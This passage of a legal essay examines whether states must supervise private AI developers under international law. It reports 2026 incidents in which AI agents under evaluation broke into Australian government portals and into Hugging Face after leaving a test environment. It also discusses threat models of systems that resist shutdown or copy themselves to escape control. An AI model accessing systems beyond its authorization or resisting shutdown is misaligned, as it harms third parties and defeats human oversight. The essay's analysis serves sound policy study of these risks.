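The ICJ concluded that the duty covers global harm as well as direct cross-border harm, such as fumes blowing from one country into the next. Some governments had argued that it covered only direct harm and so excluded climate change, because emissions from everywhere build up in the atmosphere and affect the whole world. The court saw no reason for this limit, since it had already applied the duty to areas beyond any state's control in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons.

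In *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, Brunnée welcomes this step because the court's earlier judgments on the duty had all concerned disputes over transboundary effects. She also highlights the finding that each state keeps its own obligation even when many states and companies create a risk together. That could matter for AI, because State A's most likely excuse is that a competitor abroad would build the same system if State A's company stopped. By analogy with the climate opinion, State A would still have to address the part of the risk it controls.

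The analogy has limits. The ICJ extended the duty to more diffuse harm but not to a new kind of harm, because the climate is part of the environment. It also called the standard of care "stringent" because evidence assembled by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, had established the risk beyond dispute. The risk of losing control of AI is not as well established.

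### Does the duty extend beyond the environment?

State B's argument starts from the wording of *Corfu Channel*. The ICJ referred to the "rights of other States" and did not mention the environment, and the harm in that case was to sailors and ships. If the environmental duty is one application of a broader principle, that principle should also cover other serious harms. It would be strange if State A had to protect State B's forests from sulphur but could ignore a runaway program that was shutting down State B's hospitals.

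The climate opinion gives this argument some support. Opponents of the duty had essentially argued that the court had never applied it to a problem like climate change, and they lost. State A would make a similar objection about AI.

State A replies that a broad phrase in a judgment cannot by itself create a customary rule, and that nearly all the relevant state practice concerns the environment. In *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Global Commons*, Brunnée and Schrijver (2023) call the harm prevention rule the central rule of international environmental law. Even within that field, they find little concrete state practice on harm to areas outside national territory, such as the high seas. There is even less state practice on harm from AI.

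The International Law Commission's other 2001 text, its articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities, points to a middle position. The articles cover harm to people and property as well as the environment, but only harm caused by an activity's physical consequences. That excludes, for example, the damage one country's monetary policy does to another's economy.

Governments have also been cautious about applying this duty to computers. In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts involving information technology. The wording is close to that of *Corfu Channel*, but the experts listed the rule as a voluntary norm. Governments disagree about whether the underlying duty is binding anyway.

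The middle position seems the most defensible. The rule has never depended on a particular technology, and both old cases involved physical damage, so there is no good reason to exempt an AI system that kills people or destroys property abroad. State A could object that fumes cross a border, whereas a hacked power station fails because of a signal. That distinction looks artificial when a patient dies as a result, but no international court has ruled on it. If State B wants the duty to cover harm with no physical effects, that would be a larger step. In the climate opinion, the ICJ repeated its old warning that it cannot "anticipate the law before the legislator has laid it down".

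### Which AI harms would count

An AI-enabled pandemic is State B's strongest example. It would kill people in State B through an ordinary physical process, and it might qualify even if the duty covers only the environment. Brunnée and Schrijver understand "environment" to include all biological forms and the relationships between them, and in 1996 the ICJ described it as including "the very health of human beings". State A would do better to dispute its own role than to argue that a pandemic is the wrong kind of harm, especially if a terrorist group used the AI system to make the pathogen. The dispute would then be about what State A should have done to prevent the misuse.

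Damage to infrastructure counts if the physical effects are serious enough. In the final stage of the running example, the system disables power and hospitals in State B and many people die. That is harm to persons and property on any reading of the duty except a purely environmental one. The earlier incident, in which a network of clinics loses its booking system for an afternoon, is probably too minor to count. The permanent loss of a country's tax records would fall between these cases, since nothing physical breaks but the harm is severe. State B would then have to rely on the broad reading of *Corfu Channel* and show that the intrusion violated one of its rights.

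The duty almost certainly does not cover economic disruption on its own. Suppose State A's company releases an AI system that does accounting and customer service so cheaply that thousands of firms in State B close. State B has suffered a loss, but it has no general right to protection from foreign competition. The *Trail Smelter* tribunal's refusal to compensate local businesses gives State A some support, though that part of the award concerned which losses were too remote to compensate, not which harms a state must prevent. The duty can cover economic losses that follow directly from physical damage. For example, if a blackout ruins the stock in a refrigerated warehouse, the lost stock is damage to property.

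Loss of control over an AI system can cause harm but is not itself a harm. A system that its developers cannot switch off, but which stays inside one data center in State A, has not yet injured anyone abroad. State B would have to explain how the system could come to kill people or destroy property in State B. If that explanation is credible, the harm could be larger than in any existing case, up to the death of most or all of State B's population. The unusual cause of the harm would be a poor reason to exclude it from the duty.

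A shift in military power does not count as harm under the no-harm rule. If State A's system works perfectly and gives it a decisive advantage, State B is weaker and has good reason to be afraid, but nobody has damaged its people, property or environment. Treating relative weakness as harm would also turn the rule into a limit on armaments, which *Nicaragua* rules out unless a state has accepted it. The no-harm rule therefore covers the accidents and misuse that worry supporters of MAIM, but not their fear that one state will dominate its rivals. If State A threatened or attacked State B with the system, State B would rely on the rules about force instead.

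### How likely and how bad

During training, State B has suffered no harm, so its claim depends on risk. According to Brunnée's account of the climate opinion, the duty to prevent arises when there is a risk of significant harm to the environment. Whether such a risk exists depends on how probable or foreseeable the harm is and how severe it would be. The state must take more care as either increases.

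The International Law Commission's articles on prevention cover both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. "Significant" is a lower threshold than the "serious consequence" required in *Trail Smelter*, but it still excludes trivial effects.

All the figures in the following comparison are invented for illustration. Each activity takes place in State A and could kill people in State B.

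| Activity | Chance of an accident per year | Deaths in State B if it happens | Average deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly maintained chemical plant near the border | 1 in 10 | 20 | 2 |
| AI system that automates AI research | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| AI software that schedules cross-border trains | 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 0.002 |

The last column is the chance of an accident multiplied by the number of deaths. The chemical plant qualifies because an accident is fairly likely and would cause significant harm. The research system qualifies because an accident, though very unlikely, would be a disaster. The train software probably falls below the threshold, since an accident is just as unlikely as with the research system and would do far less damage. State A would therefore be mistaken to defend its program merely by showing that a catastrophe is improbable.

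No court requires this multiplication, and it can make a claim look more precise than it is. Suppose State A's experts put the chance of the AI disaster at 1 in 10 million instead of 1 in 10,000. The average falls from 100 deaths a year to 0.1, well below the chemical plant, although the system hasn't changed. Chemical engineers can settle that kind of disagreement by studying past accidents, but there is no record of past losses of control on this scale. State A and State B could therefore assess the same program and disagree in good faith about whether the duty applies. How far State A may rely on that uncertainty depends partly on the precautionary principle.

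## What a state must do about private AI developers

The no-harm rule binds State A, but a private company is building the AI system. State B will nearly always find it easier to object to the conduct of State A's government than to show that the company's conduct legally counts as conduct of State A.

### When a company's conduct counts as the state's

Under Article 4 of the ILC Articles, a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, including its ministries, courts, legislatures, armed forces, and regional and local authorities. Article 5 adds bodies outside the government to which domestic law gives governmental powers, such as a private firm that guards a prison, when they use those powers. Under Article 8, a state is also responsible for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Under Article 11, it is responsible for conduct that it acknowledges and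 adopts as its own. Apart from these and a few rarer situations, the acts of private people and companies are not the state's conduct.

None of these articles covers State A's company. Training a commercial AI system is not an exercise of governmental power, and the government did not order it. Financial support would not change this. In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, but did not attribute their abuses to the United States because nobody had proved that American officials had effective control of the operations that led to them. By that standard, State A could subsidise the company, sell it cheap electricity and buy its products for the army, and the training runs would still not be attributable to State A. The International Law Commission similarly considers that a state's ownership of a company does not, by itself, show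 that the state controlled a particular act.

If State A's government ordered the company to build the system, the training would be State A's conduct, but a break-in by the finished system might not be. In the Commission's view, a state that gives private people lawful instructions does not generally take on the risk that they will carry out those instructions unlawfully.

### The embassy in Tehran

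On 4 November 1979 militants overran the US embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. The attack lasted about three hours, and no Iranian police or soldiers tried to stop it. The United States brought a claim against Iran, and in *Diplomatic and Consular Staff* (1980) the ICJ considered the militants' conduct separately from the government's.

The militants held no official position, and the court had too little evidence that any Iranian authority had told them to seize the embassy. Three days before the attack, Ayatollah Khomeini, the country's religious leader, had urged students to expand their attacks on the United States and Israel. The court thought it would go too far to read his call as authorization for a specific operation. His reported congratulations on the evening of the attack did not make it an official act either.

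Iran was responsible anyway, because the Vienna Conventions on diplomatic and consular relations required it to take appropriate steps to protect the embassy. The ICJ found that the authorities knew their obligations, knew from the embassy's calls for help that they had to act urgently, had the means to act, and did nothing. Iran could not easily plead incapacity. In February 1979, Revolutionary Guards had quickly freed the ambassador from an earlier group of attackers, and two days after the embassy fell, the authorities promptly got militants to leave an Iraqi consulate.

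On 17 November Khomeini decreed that the hostages would stay until the United States handed over the former shah and his property. The court held that Iran, by approving the occupation and deciding to prolong it, had turned it into an act of state and the militants into agents of the state. State A would be in a similar position if its president learned that the company's system was inside State B's hospital networks and announced that the system would stay there until State B made some concession.

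The United States had taken countermeasures against Iran. The court noted that the United States took them after the seizure, in response to what it believed were grave violations. The court did not rule on whether they were lawful, but the case is at least an example of a state taking countermeasures over a government's failure to control private people.

The analogy is weaker for the early stages of an AI program. The treaties specified what Iran had to protect, and Iran ignored an ongoing emergency. During training, State B can rely only on a general duty and cannot point to an emergency.

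Some governments argued in the climate proceedings that states do not answer for greenhouse gases emitted by companies and individuals. The ICJ replied in its opinion that the question of attributing private conduct does not arise, because a state answers for its own failure to regulate with due diligence, for instance by not passing the laws needed to limit private emissions. The court added that a state may also fail to protect the climate by granting fossil fuel exploration licences or subsidies, and that the emissions themselves are not the wrongful act. By analogy, State B should argue that State A committed the breach by leaving the company's training run unsupervised, or by licensing and subsidising it without demanding safeguards, rather than that the training run itself is a breach.

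### When a government runs the system

State B's position improves if a government runs the AI system itself. Britain's AI Security Institute, part of a government department, tests companies' models. In the summer of 2026, it disclosed 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves, for instance by using websites and running programs) across 122 test sessions, according to Mondaq's *Frontier AI Meets Frontier Cyberlaw*. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project.

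Article 4 attributes the institute's conduct to Britain. If one of the institute's agents had disabled a foreign hospital's network, Britain could not have defended itself by saying that a private company did it. If the intrusion violated the other state's sovereignty, Britain might also have been unable to plead that it had taken reasonable care, because that defence applies only to duties of prevention. But an unsuccessful attempt probably violates nobody's rights.

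Britain might deny responsibility on the ground that the agent did something its operators never intended. Under Article 7, a state is responsible for its officials' conduct even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. The International Law Commission wrote that rule for people, and no international court has applied it to software. But the rule exists to stop states from escaping responsibility by claiming that an official disobeyed, and a state could make the same claim about software at least as easily.

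### What reasonable care requires

For a private program, the question is whether State A took enough care. The ICJ wants this "determined objectively", so State A's own opinion of its efforts does not settle it. The elements of due diligence in the climate opinion include precaution, risk assessment and notifying other states. Those most directly relevant to supervising private companies are the state's laws and their enforcement, its scientific knowledge, current standards, and its capabilities.

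A state must have laws, administrative procedures and an enforcement mechanism that cover private operators, and it must apply them vigilantly. A state that hosts a frontier laboratory (a company that develops the most capable AI models) would need at least an authority that can find out what the company is training, demand safeguards, and stop a training run that lacks them.

The main rules in late 2026 vary widely:

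| | Binding duties on frontier developers | Systems used only inside the company | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No general federal statute. California requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents | California requires regular summaries of developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
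| European Union | The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | Largely outside the Act until the developer puts the model on the EU market | The European Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| China | Rules from 2023 require public generative AI services that can influence opinion to undergo a security assessment and register | Exempt if the developer does not offer the system to the public | Regulators can order a company to suspend its service |

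OpenAI told Fortune (2026) in April that it would keep working with the American states in the absence of federal legislation, and the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. California's statute still counts in the United States' favour, because Article 4 of the Articles on State Responsibility treats the acts of regional authorities as acts of the state. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027.

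The EU's rules are the strongest on paper, but like China's, they focus on what a company offers to customers at home, while State B is worried about a system that could do damage abroad before anyone sells it. California's rules cover internal use, but mostly by requiring companies to report on themselves.

Penalties and lawsuits can also make companies careful. American law offers some of these incentives, but nobody knows how well they work for AI agents. According to law firms cited in Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026), the main federal statute against hacking requires intent, and no court has decided how to establish intent when a program breaks in without human direction. Scholars interviewed for The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* saw more potential in civil suits for negligence. Rossini's *When AI Agents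 Act, Who Answers?* (December 2026) still found essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

Some proposals would widen these gaps. OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444. The law professor Gabriel Weil argued in Fortune that it required very little of developers and in return gave them near-total protection from liability for extreme events. If State A passed a law like that, State B could cite it as evidence of carelessness.

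The ICJ requires states to actively pursue the scientific information they need to judge how likely and how serious a harm is. State A therefore cannot defend itself by saying that only the company understands the system. It would need its own experts and a way to give them access to models before release.

The EU has the strongest legal power here too, because its AI Office can demand information about a model and evaluate it. The United States' federal testing centre relies largely on voluntary agreements with the companies. China's security assessments give its regulators information about public services, but they focus much more on the content those services produce than on whether a developer could lose control of its model.

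New knowledge makes the standard more demanding. Until the summer of 2026, when several companies reported real cases, a government could say that agents breaking into other people's systems during tests was a researcher's prediction. The law professor Ryan Calo told The Straits Times that proving such an incident was foreseeable "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". He was talking about American lawsuits, but the point also applies to states.

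The ICJ also expects states to use readily available technologies to address a risk. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests and triggers an alarm if they use the internet in unintended ways. Since such monitoring is clearly feasible, a government that hosts an AI developer would find it hard to explain why it had not made it compulsory.

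**Current standards.** Non-binding norms count here as well as treaties, so documents that create no obligation can still carry some legal weight. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, for example, leading AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks stating which risks they would consider intolerable. A company's promise doesn't bind State A, but State B can cite it as evidence of what careful developers do.

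This argument is limited because companies wrote most of the detailed standards for frontier AI themselves, whereas the non-binding decisions the ICJ had in mind came mainly from conferences of the states that had joined the climate treaties. A standard the industry sets for itself may be too low, and a government could meet it without being careful. State B can make more use of a duty that the companies accept but their government has failed to impose. OpenAI and Anthropic both told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting of AI incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A government that requires no such reports can hardly claim that they would place an unreasonable burden on its companies.

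A rich state with developed institutions must do more than a poor one. The United States, China and the larger EU members have little room to plead limited means. A small country that rents land to a foreign company's data center may have nobody able to judge what the company is training, but it must still do what it can without undue delay. The standard rises as a country's capacity grows, so a government that expands its AI industry without strengthening its regulators weakens its legal position.

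### Does due diligence bind states in cyberspace?

State A might accept the argument so far but deny that it applies to computers. This objection matters because an escaped AI system would probably do much of its damage through computer networks. Governments still disagree about whether the UN experts' voluntary norm of 2015 reflects a binding duty.

Coco and Dias (2024) note in *Handle with Care* that Finland, France and the Netherlands have called due diligence in cyberspace an obligation. Japan took the same view in 2021, but the United States said that year that it had not identified the state practice and legal conviction needed to make due diligence a general obligation. The United Kingdom, also in 2021, said state practice did not yet establish a specific customary rule for cyberspace. New Zealand was also unconvinced in 2020, and an Israeli deputy attorney general said that year that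 he saw voluntary cooperation between states but no binding rule.

Australia's position is narrower than Finland's or Japan's. In a 2017 statement, it said that a state should take reasonable steps if it knows that an internationally wrongful act is coming from its territory and can stop it. "Should" is weaker than "must", and the statement does not cover most private hacking, which is not an internationally wrongful act because private hackers do not act for a state.

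Coco and Dias try to avoid the dispute by treating due diligence as a standard of care found in many separate duties, including the no-harm rule, the *Corfu Channel* principle, human rights law and the law of armed conflict. On this view, State B does not need to find a special rule about cyberspace or AI.

This is a good reply to the United Kingdom and New Zealand, which looked for a rule specific to cyberspace and found none. It is less effective against the United States, which denied that there is a general obligation. The United States may also claim that a state is exempt from a customary rule if it objected consistently while the rule was forming.

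Coco and Dias argue that the *Corfu Channel* principle, applied to AI, requires a state to prevent and stop acts contrary to other states' rights when it knows, or should know, that they come from its territory. The duty covers acts by private companies and harm caused by malfunctions, not only wrongful acts by another state. States may have to take measures such as impact assessments, testing, continued oversight, human involvement and regulation.

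Coco and Dias's "should know" standard goes beyond the facts of *Corfu Channel*, where the ICJ concluded that Albania must actually have known about the mines. Without something like this standard, though, a government could avoid the duty by never asking what its companies were doing. Their examples, from 2021, are facial recognition, autonomous weapons and recommendation algorithms that spread disinformation. They did not consider a company whose AI agent breaks into a foreign government's website while looking for an answer to a test question.

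### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was an internal system without the usual safeguards of a public model, and OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicine as part of an evaluation. Before it accessed the portal, it tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health statistics agency.

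Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November:

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data. In California it is still 18 June |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing past training and evaluation runs |
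| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff notice the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability, inform Australia's signals intelligence agency and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |

The damage was small. OpenAI said that the agent had read parts of internal files and settings and created a small test file, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor". He also said that the agents' contacts with three other official websites appeared entirely normal. But the agents' access proved wider than this suggested. According to Information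 Age, OpenAI had confirmed by the parliamentary hearing on 6 October that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, within at least five federal and state government websites.

Australian ministers were angrier about the delay. OpenAI attributed the gap between August and September to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told the inquiry that the company should have informed those affected much sooner. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email.

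### Did the United States fail to take care?

Attribution is the easy question. Cory Alpert observes in the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* that nobody suggests the US government ordered the intrusion. OpenAI does not appear to have ordered it either. Australia would therefore have to complain about US supervision of OpenAI.

A complaint about the June incident would probably fail. The harm was well below the "significant" level that the no-harm rule requires, so Australia would have to rely on the broader wording of *Corfu Channel* and show that the agent had violated one of Australia's rights. It would also have to show that the United States knew or should have known. The best-known break-ins by AI agents during tests became public only in July, and no American official appears in Information Age's timeline, which runs to 19 September.

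Australia's best argument would be that the United States had no system for finding out. California's law, as enacted in 2025, mostly requires reports of incidents that involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in ways that materially increase catastrophic risk. A quiet intrusion into a foreign statistics portal probably fits none of these categories, and no general federal AI statute covered it. Real-time monitoring was presumably possible before June, since OpenAI introduced it within months of the breach.

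The United States could reply that this criticism relies on hindsight. In June, hardly any government required such monitoring. Australia itself had no mandatory reporting of AI incidents and was still considering it in October. If reasonable care is judged by the standards of the time, the United States did not obviously fall short.

Australia's reaction also helps the United States. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese expressed his "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). His government set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether anyone had committed a crime under Australian law. It publicly treated the incident as misconduct by a company, not as a breach of international law by the United States. One incident between close allies proves little about customary international law,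 but a rule is harder to establish if states do not invoke it when they have the chance.

The attack on Hugging Face in July weakens the United States' position in later incidents. OpenAI models left a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a US-based platform that hosts AI models. Because the company is American, the attack was mainly a domestic matter and the no-harm rule had little relevance. But according to Mondaq, the attack was reported to the FBI, so federal authorities knew that summer what OpenAI's agents could do. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests. Two of the organisations had not noticed until Anthropic called.

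From then on, a careful government would have made its laboratories search their records for other victims and tell those victims quickly. OpenAI did this search and had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, but it waited four weeks to tell Australia. No general federal AI law set a deadline for doing so.

The American response was limited. *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face attack. The White House obtained its voluntary accord at the end of September. Around the same time, OpenAI reported another hack to the government of New South Wales, this time within 48 hours. If a similar intrusion now causes serious damage abroad, the United States can no longer plausibly claim that it had no warning, and it will have few binding measures to show that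 it took care.

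## What the precautionary principle adds when the science is unsettled

When State B accuses State A of supervising its AI company carelessly, State A can reply that nobody knows whether the company's system is dangerous. It may see no reason to burden a valuable industry while scientists disagree. The usual legal answer is the precautionary principle, the idea that a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing measures against serious or irreversible harm.

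### The wording of Principle 15

The best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, a non-binding text that governments adopted at a UN environment conference in 1992. The judges quoted it in the International Court of Justice's *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), the climate opinion. It is only two sentences long, but most of its phrases matter to State B:

- "In order to protect the environment" gives the purpose. State A can argue that a rule with this purpose has nothing to do with software.
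- "Shall be widely applied by States according to their capabilities" is mandatory language, and it demands more of rich states than of poor ones. The declaration calls precaution an "approach", which sounds less like a legal rule than "principle". The ICJ avoids choosing and writes "approach or principle".
- "Threats of serious or irreversible damage" sets the threshold. Human extinction would be both serious and irreversible, while a clinic's lost afternoon of bookings is neither.
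- "Lack of full scientific certainty" describes evidence that is incomplete, not evidence that is missing altogether.
- "Shall not be used as a reason for postponing" removes one excuse. State A may still refuse a measure for other reasons, for example because it would not work.
- "Cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation" lets a government choose the cheapest measure that does the job.

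Principle 15 therefore tells State A that it may not wait for proof, but not what it must do in the meantime.

### A duty of its own, or a guide to other duties

Lawyers disagree about how this text came to be binding. The most ambitious claim is that precaution is now a customary duty in its own right. If so, State B could accuse State A of breaching it without relying on the no-harm rule. Druzin and colleagues cite scholars who have argued this since the 1990s, but also a 2006 finding by a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel that no international court had authoritatively recognized such a duty.

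Druzin and colleagues call precaution a general principle of international law. They point to its adoption in many national legal systems and to treaties on the climate, air pollution, the oceans, biodiversity and chemicals. They may be right, but a general principle does not necessarily create obligations of its own. The ICJ has held that good faith, which is also a general principle, does not create obligations where none would otherwise exist.

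A more modest view is that precaution only guides how states interpret and apply their existing duties. State B would then still need to rely on the no-harm rule, and precaution would help determine how much evidence of danger obliges State A to act.

### From hormones to the seabed

In the 1990s, the European Communities argued at the WTO that precaution was customary law. They were defending a ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, which the United States and Canada had challenged. In *EC-Hormones* (1998), the WTO's Appellate Body declined to decide whether precaution had that status. Druzin and colleagues quote its remark that, at least outside environmental law, the principle "still awaits authoritative formulation". The Appellate Body added that precaution does not by itself override the ordinary reading of a treaty. The Europeans lost because they had not based the ban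 on an adequate risk assessment.

In *Southern Bluefin Tuna* (1999), Australia and New Zealand asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) to stop Japan's experimental fishing. Japan said the experiment would reduce uncertainty about the tuna stock, but Australia and New Zealand thought the stock was too depleted for the experiment to be safe. AI developers make an argument like Japan's when they say they must build advanced systems to learn how to make them safe.

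The tribunal left the scientific dispute unresolved and told all three states to act with "prudence and caution". It also told them to refrain from experimental fishing unless the others agreed or the catch counted against their national quotas. This case comes closer than any other in this line to halting an activity because of an unresolved scientific dispute. But this was a court's temporary order, and an arbitral tribunal revoked it a year later after finding that it lacked jurisdiction over the dispute.

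A chamber of ITLOS went further in *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011). "The Area" is the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, where a private company may mine only if a state sponsors it. According to the American Society of International Law, the mining regulations already recognised precaution, but the chamber held that precaution was part of a sponsoring state's due diligence even where those regulations did not apply. The chamber also saw a "trend" towards making precaution customary law, which implies that it was not yet.

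Much of this fits State A, which also has to supervise a private company doing something scientists do not fully understand. One difference is that a sponsoring state has vouched for its mining company under a treaty, while State A has only let its company operate.

In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice listed precaution among its "guiding principles", separately from the customary duties to prevent harm and to cooperate. It said that these principles were not "standalone obligations" under the climate treaties. Being listed still had some value because it made precaution part of the applicable law, whereas the court left out the "polluter pays" principle.

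The ICJ also adopted the test from the seabed opinion, under which a state fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". State B can therefore rely on precaution without proving that it is a customary duty. But precaution only guides how states apply the no-harm rule, so if that rule does not cover a particular AI danger, precaution will not extend the rule to it.

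### The argument that states must regulate extinction risk

Druzin and colleagues have made the fullest attempt to apply the precautionary principle to AI. They argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction.

Druzin and colleagues start with two technical problems. The control problem is how people could keep control of a system more intelligent than they are. Such a system might resist being switched off, because it could not achieve its goal while off, and it might copy itself across the internet so that unplugging one machine would not stop it. The alignment problem is how to make a system pursue what people actually want rather than a literal or distorted version of it. The worst outcome is to fail at both. Druzin and colleagues think humanity may get only one attempt, whereas it can correct some of its climate change mistakes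 as it goes.

Druzin and colleagues do not claim that AI is likely to cause extinction. They say that most of the experts who warn of it consider the risk unclear and therefore impossible to dismiss. Scientists sometimes agree that a risk exists, sometimes agree that it is possible but not on how likely it is, and sometimes dispute whether it exists at all. Druzin and colleagues place extinction by AI among the disputed risks and argue that precaution applies even to those. They compare AI with climate change in 1991, when Vanuatu's ambassador told negotiators that small islands could not wait for conclusive proof, because the events that proved the danger might kill the islanders.

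Critics such as the law professor John McGinnis argue that AI's benefits are certain and its existential risks speculative, so regulating now would do more harm than good. Druzin and colleagues reply that Principle 15 requires measures to be cost-effective, meaning that they achieve their goal as cheaply as possible, but does not require governments to show that the benefits exceed the costs. They also cite Cass Sunstein, perhaps the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, because he accepts a narrower "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potential disasters whose probability nobody can estimate.

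They conclude that states must regulate AI and cooperate with one another in doing so. They deliberately leave open what the regulation should contain.

### From the environment to technology

The argument must extend the precautionary principle from environmental protection to AI. Druzin and colleagues note that treaties on chemicals and biotechnology apply precaution to human health, and that a WTO agreement lets governments take provisional health measures when the evidence is insufficient. They also argue that the principle was about people from the start, because the Rio Declaration places human beings "at the centre of concerns for sustainable development".

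These examples show that states can extend precaution to a new field by writing it into a treaty, but not that it applies there without one. No treaty has applied it to the risk of losing control of AI. The point about people is weaker still, because most laws exist to benefit people and that doesn't make them interchangeable. Arie Trouwborst, whom Druzin and colleagues cite as a contrary view, thought in 2007 that general international law confined the principle to the environment.

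State B can avoid much of this dispute by relying on precaution only as a guide to what due diligence requires. If the no-harm rule covers an AI system that could shut down foreign hospitals, State A must exercise due diligence over that system, and the ICJ considers precaution part of due diligence. State A could object that the court was discussing the duty to prevent environmental harm. But it would then have to explain why a government exercising reasonable care could ignore warnings about hospitals when it could not ignore warnings about the environment.

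### Permission, duty and the demand to stop

Some of the authorities that Druzin and colleagues cite establish only that a state may take precautions. In *EC-Hormones* and a later dispute over asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that a government may base health measures on a minority scientific opinion if it comes from qualified and respected sources. Both cases were brought against governments that had regulated, so the rulings would help State A defend restrictions on AI against a trading partner's complaint, but they do not help State B show that State A had to impose them.

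The seabed and climate opinions are much better authority for a duty. Druzin and colleagues also rely on *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), in which the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to seriously assess the risks of an industrial plant or to inform the public. These authorities support a duty to investigate a plausible danger and to respond with measures that match what the investigation finds.

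State B wants more than that. It wants the training run to stop, and there is some support for such a demand. The UN General Assembly's World Charter for Nature of 1982 says that activities "should not proceed" where their potential adverse effects are not fully understood. Druzin and colleagues think it logical to make developers prove that their products are safe before selling them, since developers hold most of the relevant information. But the charter is not binding, and Druzin and colleagues concede that this reversal of the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support. In 2010 the ICJ, ruling on a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, refused to infer such a reversal from the precautionary approach.

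A rule about sales would also come too late for State B, because the company in the running example trains its system and then uses it internally, without offering it to anyone.

The reference to cost-effective measures helps State A. If outside testing, strict monitoring and better security would reduce the danger enough, State A may choose them and let the training continue. It would have to stop the run only if no lesser measure would be enough. State B might be able to show this for a system that nobody knows how to contain, but it would need evidence about that particular system rather than general fears about AI.

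### The right to life as a second route

The other half of the argument is based on human rights. Druzin and colleagues begin with the right to life in Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. They also regard this right as customary law. Human rights law is attractive partly because several human rights bodies already hear complaints, while it may be hard to find an international court with the power to hear a claim about precaution alone.

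The ban on arbitrary killing constrains a government that builds AI itself, but human rights treaties do not directly bind private companies. Druzin and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the state's positive duty to protect life. The European Court of Human Rights has applied this duty even to natural disasters, so it should not matter that the threat comes from a machine. Under this duty, governments must have laws and agencies that license and supervise dangerous activities, and they must investigate when people die. Druzin and colleagues add that developers who go ahead despite a grave risk deserve more blame if they cannot predict what their system will do.

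State A could answer that AI also saves lives. Druzin and colleagues themselves cite a UNESCO recommendation that encourages states to use AI to protect the right to life, for example against disease outbreaks. That supports using AI in medicine, but it is a weak reason to leave unsupervised a system that automates AI research.

It is less clear how much evidence triggers the duty. In a case about police protection, the European Court asked whether the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to someone's life. State B could hardly show such a risk while the AI is still being trained. Druzin and colleagues prefer the broader approach of the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant. The committee's General Comment 36 extends the duty to reasonably foreseeable threats to life, even if nobody dies, and endorses a precautionary approach to environmental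 damage. The committee's comments carry weight but do not bind states.

Two of the cases Druzin and colleagues cite support their argument less than they suggest. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), Torres Strait Islanders complained about rising seas. The UN Human Rights Committee did consider threats 10 to 15 years ahead, as Druzin and colleagues say, but it found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act. It did find violations of other rights. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), officials had been warned about a waste site, but the case reached the European Court of Human Rights only after a methane explosion there had killed 39 people. The court held the government responsible, but it might not have found a breach of the right to life before the explosion.

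The covenant's territorial scope is a bigger obstacle for State B than the evidence is. A state owes these rights to individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The International Court of Justice reads this as including people abroad when the state exercises jurisdiction over them, as in occupied territory, but a patient in one of State B's hospitals is not under State A's authority in that way.

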